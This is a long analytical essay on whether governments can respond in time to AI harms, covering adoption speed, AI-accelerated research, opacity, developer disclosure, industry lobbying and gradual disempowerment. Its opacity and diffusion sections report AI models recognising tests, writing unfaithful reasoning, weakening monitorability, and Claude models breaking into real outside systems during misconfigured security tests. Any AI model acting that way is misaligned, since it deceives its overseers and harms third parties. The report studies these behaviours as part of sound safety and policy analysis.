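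Harm also doesn't have to grow smoothly. An AI that can manage nineteen of the twenty steps in an attack may be almost useless to an attacker, and a small improvement could make it very useful. Harm can also spread quickly through a service that people already use. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days around the new year of 2026. The length of tasks AI could complete and the number of AI users didn't grow much in those eleven days, but X had put the feature in front of a huge existing audience.

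### The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology rests on slow adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that companies, regulators and users have many chances to intervene after a model improves and before the improvement affects society. They think this would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system and better technical design would not remove them.

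The best evidence in "AI as Normal Technology," an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is adopted slowly comes from uses where mistakes are dangerous. The essay draws on a list of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways their developers do not foresee. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it did well in Epic's own tests partly by detecting that a doctor had spotted the problem. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

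Learning from mistakes is also slower when mistakes can kill people. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because their developers could not let them crash millions of times. Even harmless technologies can take that long to raise productivity. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

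For safety-critical uses, this argument is persuasive. A hospital can stop using a bad prediction tool, and a medical regulator can refuse to approve one, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. If companies adopt AI slowly in these areas, Europe's delay will also do less damage. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count regulation, including the AI Act's high-risk duties, among the reasons adoption is slow. Governments cannot safely use slow adoption as a reason to relax these rules if the rules help cause it.

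Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours, and suggested that personal computers might have spread faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and that surveys of individuals miss companies whose software calls AI models directly. It accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but attributes this to the institutions and holds that it does not make AI a normal technology.

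### Harm without wide use

Slow adoption does not protect against harms that a few people can cause. Suppose 1,000 people try to use AI to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 0.1 per cent. Doubling the number of people who try raises it to about 0.2 per cent. If a better model instead raises each person's chance to one in 10,000, the total chance rises to almost 10 per cent, even though nobody new has adopted AI.

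Cyberattacks come closest to this pattern. An attacker doesn't need to get a regulator's approval or retrain a workforce. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a single Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

A model can cause harm even before a company deploys it for a task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but it was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that an ordinary external limit, a properly isolated network, would have prevented all four. But the limit has to work every time, and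 the years that slow adoption gives institutions do not help if the accident happens during testing.

Most cyberattacks do repairable damage, so these cases are only partial evidence about irreversible harm. A released pathogen would be much worse, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* names biological risk as the most concrete route to catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even if dangerous people have these models. This partly answers the objection, provided somebody builds the defences before they are needed.

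Slow diffusion can also work against the defenders. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could improve faster, leaving less time to learn from weaker systems. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (EconoTimes,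 *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's broader estimate is a roughly twofold acceleration, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and METR thinks AI probably caused most of it.

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, sets out the reasoning. Capability grows through both greater computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally,

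research output = √(labour × computing power)

With computing power unchanged, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra therefore estimates a boost to labour of four to nine times, or perhaps ten by now because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a boost of about twelve times.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same one-off gain later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise dates the general acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models,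 and finds it in three of four measures. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders cannot check whether that evidence rules out a one-off gain.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up the lab's progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on a measured index,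 while the later statement is an executive's judgement. The lab may also have changed between the two statements, since it released several models that autumn.

Direct tests show a real but limited effect. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. METR (2026) thinks Claude Mythos 5.2, an even newer model, is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers firmly rejected them.

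Full automation would not necessarily lead to runaway progress either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the recent doubling disproves the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, but that the shortage could still slow research later. Even without runaway progress, AI could make late responses more likely. If it halved the time a danger takes to double, it would also halve the time a society has to respond.

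### Could AI shorten the response lag?

AI can also help the people who respond, most clearly by detecting problems. Software that compared records from many hospitals might have connected thalidomide with birth defects much earlier. AI can also search computer code for flaws, and sometimes prove that a program is free of them. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

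Finding a flaw faster does not mean everyone fixes it faster. Organisations are now rushing to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can break systems. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency in November 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

Agreeing and deciding are harder to speed up. The companies that sold leaded petrol kept the argument about its dangers going for half a century, and AI could help a company raise doubts as easily as it helps scientists answer them. An AI could draft a European law in an afternoon, but 27 governments would still have to agree on it. Kapoor and colleagues see more room for improvement in slow procedures such as drug trials, where computer simulation might replace some testing, and they want regulators to redesign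 these procedures. But public agencies would first have to adopt the tools, and their habits, staff and rules change as slowly as those of the businesses they regulate.

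## Opacity

A response can begin only once somebody has noticed the danger, and three kinds of opacity may keep people from seeing a danger from AI. Technical opacity means developers cannot fully explain why a model acts as it does, which mainly slows detection. Causal opacity means a harm is hard to trace to AI, which mainly slows agreement on the cause. Institutional opacity means companies and governments hold information that others lack, including information about unreleased models. This mainly slows decisions, because legislators cannot act on information they do not have, but it can also slow detection and agreement, as it did with leaded petrol.

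### Models that nobody can fully explain

Training shapes a large AI model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the model does well at its task. Engineers do not write the rules it follows, and nobody can tell how it will behave just by looking at those numbers. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out how models produce their answers. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The team's methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

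Even when no one can explain how a product works, regulators can control it by testing what it does, as long as it does the same thing in use as in the tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide without knowing how it worked.

That is less certain with AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. Regulators missed this for years, until researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the software because they had written it, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone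 knowing.

Developers therefore also watch their models at work. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on interviews with 25 experts, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, uses the word "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) for how well people can tell what a system is doing from this kind of evidence.

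A model's written reasoning can be misleading. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Training can make this worse, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to make it look good. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this grading pressure, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did so "quite a lot".

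AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. The technical paper behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May. Monitors still catch a good deal, but if the trend continues, detection will take longer while models become capable of more harm.

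### What companies and governments keep to themselves

Outsiders can't test a model they have never heard of. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. It also disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the more serious disclosure. The public learned of the gap fifteen months after it opened.

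#### METR's review

The August report also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model were misaligned.

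In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

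The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission matters because a safety argument based on models' limited capabilities stops holding as they improve, and monitoring is part of what would have to replace it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they checked the company's reasoning without testing its models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

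#### Being right without showing it

METR has more than once agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found fault with the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

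The same question arose in the autumn, when METR had much wider access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a legislator would probably find "less than two" more reassuring.

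In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The new terms still let Anthropic redact what METR publishes, but METR may tell readers that material was removed and whether the findings depend on it. METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is moving included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since faster rivals would leave everybody less time. But the cuts also leave much of the best evidence about how long governments have to respond with one company and one nonprofit.

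#### Other developers and the US government

Anthropic discloses more than many of its competitors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their data, computing power, models and users. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had added new questions and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The developers were most secretive about training data, training compute, and what happens once people use their models. Anyone trying to detect harm would need that last kind of information. Kapoor, who helped write the index, expects AI to transform society slowly, so people can want more disclosure without expecting a catastrophe.

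The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that outsiders do not know what the framework contains, which companies take part or what its legal basis is.

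The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. Officials withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

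There is a case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers who know the questions can train a model to pass them, and attackers could learn which dangers nobody checks for. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the framework's legal basis. Without the framework's text, outside experts cannot say whether the testing would catch a dangerous model.

### Harm that is hard to trace

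Suppose a product injures 10 of every 10,000 people who use it. If the injury normally strikes one person in 100,000, doctors will soon notice, because they will see ten cases where they expected almost none. But if a tenth of people suffer the same injury anyway, doctors will see about 1,010 cases where they expected 1,000. Chance typically moves that number by about 30 in either direction, so doctors could not tell the extra ten cases from random variation. Researchers would have to compare about 1.4 million users with as many non-users to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference.

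Thalidomide caused a rare and striking injury, yet doctors took years to connect it with the drug. Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as depression, fraud and job losses, may be harder to trace because they were common before AI existed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning. Many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and the figure does not show whether talking to it helped or harmed them. OpenAI has the conversations that might help answer this, just as Meta had its own research on teenagers.

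AI's effect on jobs is also unclear. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to report a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Two months later, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings could be right, since young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labour market. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring also hit some of the same occupations around the same time.

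AI can also contribute to harm through how people respond to it. For example, organisations hurry to patch flaws that AI has found, and such patching may have caused an outage at the National Security Agency. A count of AI incidents might never include that outage.

Even a direct attack can go unattributed for months. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter write in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and that independent researchers discovered this only recently. They argue that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. Lawsuits and fines provide much of the corrective feedback, and they depend on showing who or what did the damage.

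### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts with the backing of some thirty governments, named this problem the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

Societies have taken precautions that proved unnecessary, such as the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, and taken others decades too late, such as Britain's ban on asbestos. According to the theory of quasi-option value, people should wait when they can expect to learn more, but opacity may prevent them from learning.

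In the example of the dam, building at once was worth £100 million and waiting for the survey was worth £120 million. Now suppose that a private company owns the survey and publishes it with probability q. If the company keeps it secret, the government can do no better than leave the valley alone, which is worth £90 million on average. Waiting is then worth

120q + 90(1 − q) = 90 + 30q

in millions of pounds, which is more than £100 million only if q is greater than one third. If the company would never publish, a law forcing it to do so would be worth £20 million, before counting the cost of the law. For AI the numbers are unknown, but the reasoning is similar. A government that waits for evidence without requiring anyone to provide it may be no wiser at the end.

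In a 2025 paper on evidence-based AI policy, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper recommended starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document, report and allow outside scrutiny. Such rules impose little burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but a company that must report whatever it finds may search less thoroughly for problems.

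### Is AI more opaque than asbestos or lead?

Asbestos diseases develop slowly, which hid the harm, and companies obscured the dangers of both asbestos and lead. In some ways researchers are better placed to study the dangers of AI. They can copy a model and test the copies in thousands of situations before release, including some too dangerous to try in the real world. Nobody could have rerun forty years of a factory worker's life to see which dust caused the cancer. By its own count, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

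AI agents also leave records. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. But records help only if somebody looks in the right place. According to Anthropic's September assessment, an earlier and much smaller search had missed a break-in from January. It was discovered in August because staff were assembling transcripts for METR.

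Some AI companies publish their own failures, whereas the directors of the Rochdale asbestos factory tried to stop Richard Doll from publishing his findings. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for disclosing things it did not have to, presuming that it left out nothing worse. Outsiders mostly have to presume the same. A company that volunteers bad news can also stop when the news gets worse or the competition gets harder.

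AI is a harder case than leaded petrol in two respects. The lead in petrol was the same substance in 1972 as in 1922, so Clair Patterson's results applied to all of it, but a careful study of one AI model may not apply to the next, which can arrive within months. Unlike lead, an AI model may also act differently when it is being tested.

People should be able to detect many dangers of AI sooner than they detected those of asbestos, particularly dangers that show up in tests or logs. There is less reason to expect them to agree on causes sooner, because companies again hold much of the evidence and the suspected harms are often harms that are common anyway. They may also have less time. A danger that doubles every six months grows about three and a half times in eleven months, which is how long Anthropic's filters were off for contractors.

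### Disclosure that would shorten detection

Quick reporting of failures and near misses would probably help most, provided it covered models in internal use as well as released ones. The reports would have to go to a body that could compare them across companies, because each AI company sees mainly its own incidents, just as individual doctors saw only a few of the babies injured by thalidomide.

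Because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes, American aviation has let pilots do so in confidence since 1976, through an office run by NASA. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI company might look harder for problems if reporting them honestly brought similar protection, although a regulator would not want to extend it to recklessness.

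Evaluators need to see the evidence behind a company's conclusions and be able to publish their own conclusions without its permission. The terms of METR's November work come closer to this than the October arrangement, under which Anthropic held a veto. For harms that are hard to trace, outside researchers would need privacy-protected data on how people use AI and what happens to them afterwards. Ideally, the data would begin before nearly everyone uses AI, while there are still non-users for comparison. Robert Kehoe had no such comparison group for lead, because everyone already had it in their bodies by the time he looked for people without it.

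A regulator could receive much of this information in confidence, which would answer the objection that publishing it helps attackers and rivals. But the public would then have to trust the regulator. Publishing the number of incidents, their severity and how long each took to discover would let outsiders check whether detection was getting faster, while revealing very little that an attacker could use.

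## Concentration of control and people's bargaining power

Knowing about a danger helps only if somebody has the power to act on it, which for AI depends partly on who controls the technology. Production is concentrated when a few organisations make a technology or its essential inputs, and political influence when a few people have much of the money, expertise and access to officials that affect government decisions. Everyone else depends on bargaining power, the ability to win concessions by withholding something that others need, such as work, taxes, votes or permission to build.

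### Who makes frontier AI

A few companies develop the most capable models. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the main rivals, with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX also developing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion.

These companies rely on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

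Much of the computing power is in a few very large data centres. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest sites had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Money, expertise and access

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and to groups that keep their donors secret. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) puts the super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

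The donors want different things. Leading the Future, the largest network, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

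Lobbying costs less but goes on between elections. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of the year. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

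The newer companies are increasing their lobbying fastest. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year before. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, which gives the companies many proposals to lobby on.

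Companies also gain influence because governments want their expertise. Doezema and Frahm, writing in The New Atlantis, counted at least 26 people with ties to large technology companies among the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI. In 2020 the group proposed an unenforceable checklist for developers to assess themselves. Critics suspect that companies use such discussions of ethics to delay laws. But a group without anyone who had built a large AI system might have proposed unworkable rules.

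### Two effects on regulation

A government can inspect five companies more easily than five thousand. The CFC treaty was workable partly because there were only a few large producers. An inspector could visit every leading American AI developer in a week or two. Governments can also act through the suppliers. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, with varying strictness. These restrictions would hardly be practical if hundreds of companies made the chips.

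But a few companies can also organise against a rule more easily than the public can organise for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. Yet each company has a strong incentive to hire lobbyists to avoid losing $1 billion, while hardly anyone will spend a weekend campaigning for a rule that is worth $50 to them.

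Companies that cannot stop a rule may still shape it. A large developer might welcome expensive safety requirements that a small competitor could not afford. That is a reason to scrutinize rules that Anthropic supports as well as those that OpenAI's president opposes, although a rule that suits a company can still protect the public.

DuPont could give up CFCs without losing much, but AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could accept rules on how they build it, but they would probably fight a ban on building it.

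Governments may side with AI companies because they see them as strategic assets. Jedlička describes a "tech-industrial complex" of AI companies, banks, investors, research organisations and government agencies. President Trump's administration regards this network as critical to American leadership in AI and to military dominance. China is also putting large public resources into AI research, partly for military use. In countries like these, the officials who would have to restrain a developer may also be its customers.

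### Open weights

Developers can reduce a few companies' control over AI by publishing their models' weights. Researchers can then study the models without a company's permission, and businesses in smaller countries can use AI that no American company can switch off.

The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards, refuse dangerous customers or shut the model down. But people who download the weights can train the safeguards out of their copies, and courts cannot reach copies on thousands of computers around the world.

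The best open models are close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capabilities index. The gap was 8 points, similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares scores on 17 tests, estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The estimates may differ because developers trained their open models on material that resembles the public questions.

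Even ten months is a short time for a legislature. The European ban on nudification apps was fast, and it began to apply eleven months after the scandal that prompted it. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model, open models might well have it before a new law took effect. To prevent this, a government would need to have the law in place beforehand or persuade developers in several countries, including China, to hold back.

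The lag gives defenders some time, if they use it. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers can send out fixes sooner, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 now that it has been released.

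Open weights spread control of AI among more companies, governments and hobbyists, but they do little for people whose bargaining power comes from their work, because many employers with their own models could replace workers just as thoroughly as a few could.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of people's bargaining power as the main danger. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over their societies even if no AI rebelled and nobody seized power.

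Governments and companies serve people partly because people put deliberate pressure on them by voting, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that companies need workers, and that governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, a company or country that keeps relying on people will fall behind its competitors. Those in charge then lose less by ignoring everyone else.

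Workers can strike or refuse jobs in an industry they consider harmful, but an employer with capable AI could disregard both. Workers also have influence as customers, because consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If wages shrink, companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

Governments extended schooling and the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and don't have to bargain with taxpayers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police might not refuse.

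Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue by taxing what people earn and spend. A general strike that halves this activity costs the government 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and people only 10 per cent, the same strike costs the government 5 per cent, and ministers can wait for the strikers to run out of money.

The argument is more speculative for culture. Ideas have always needed people to keep them alive and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI could write, spread and respond to ideas without that limit. A small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and even models from other companies can now easily take on the same character.

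Kulveit and colleagues warn against relying on one of these systems to repair another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, people would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Corrective feedback would weaken in the economy, culture and politics at the same time, when people needed it.

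Societies might have no obvious disaster to react to, because people could grow richer for years while their share of economic decisions fell. They would struggle to afford land, energy or food only in the more extreme version, where AI-run businesses could outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

#### Would people lose their influence?

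Norway is a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument. It found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Political institutions can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs.

Neither example fully tests what happens when hardly anyone's work is needed. Norway was a stable democracy before it had oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work. Retired people live alongside working relatives who expect to retire too. No country has yet had to keep its elections meaningful when hardly anyone's work was necessary. Still, the examples suggest that people don't automatically lose influence when their work is no longer needed, and that countries with strong institutions would have the best chance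 of preventing that loss.

### Accumulating harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also describes a slow route to catastrophe, but hers ends with a collapse. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover until a shock it could once have withstood destroys it.

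Her main scenario is a thought experiment set in 2040 called the perfect storm MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, forged images and personalised propaganda make public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each harm makes the others worse. For example, a public that trusts nothing it reads is harder to organise against surveillance or unemployment.

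Kasirzadeh expects feedback among several parts of society, as do Kulveit and colleagues, and neither account needs an AI that plots against people. In Kasirzadeh's account, an irreversible collapse needs a trigger. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could irreversibly lose control without one, even in a prosperous and orderly society.

Accumulating harms are difficult for regulators. One agency might handle fraud, another power cuts and a third unemployment, and each could reasonably conclude that its own problem was tolerable. But the deadline for acting would depend on the combined damage and on the size of the next shock, which no one can know in advance. Still, a society that dealt well with even some of these harms would be less fragile, so ordinary regulation of fraud or surveillance could also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

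### The missing conflict

Jedlička mainly criticizes these two accounts. He objects that they describe societies as drifting systems, with hardly anyone fighting over the direction. He finds the gradual disempowerment account's treatment of revolution, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped police to prevent, especially passive.

Jedlička argues that explanations of what is going wrong can mobilise people. Karl Marx predicted conflict between workers and capitalists, and political movements then used his theory to organise it. The printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation, and the disputes that followed contributed to a long series of European wars. People who lose their jobs may likewise mobilise against whatever they blame. Jedlička notes that whether AI caused a company's lay-offs may matter less than whether the public thinks it did.

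He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Countries have different laws, labour movements and political systems. Some might restrict AI after a revolt while others embraced it, and people could learn from the comparison.

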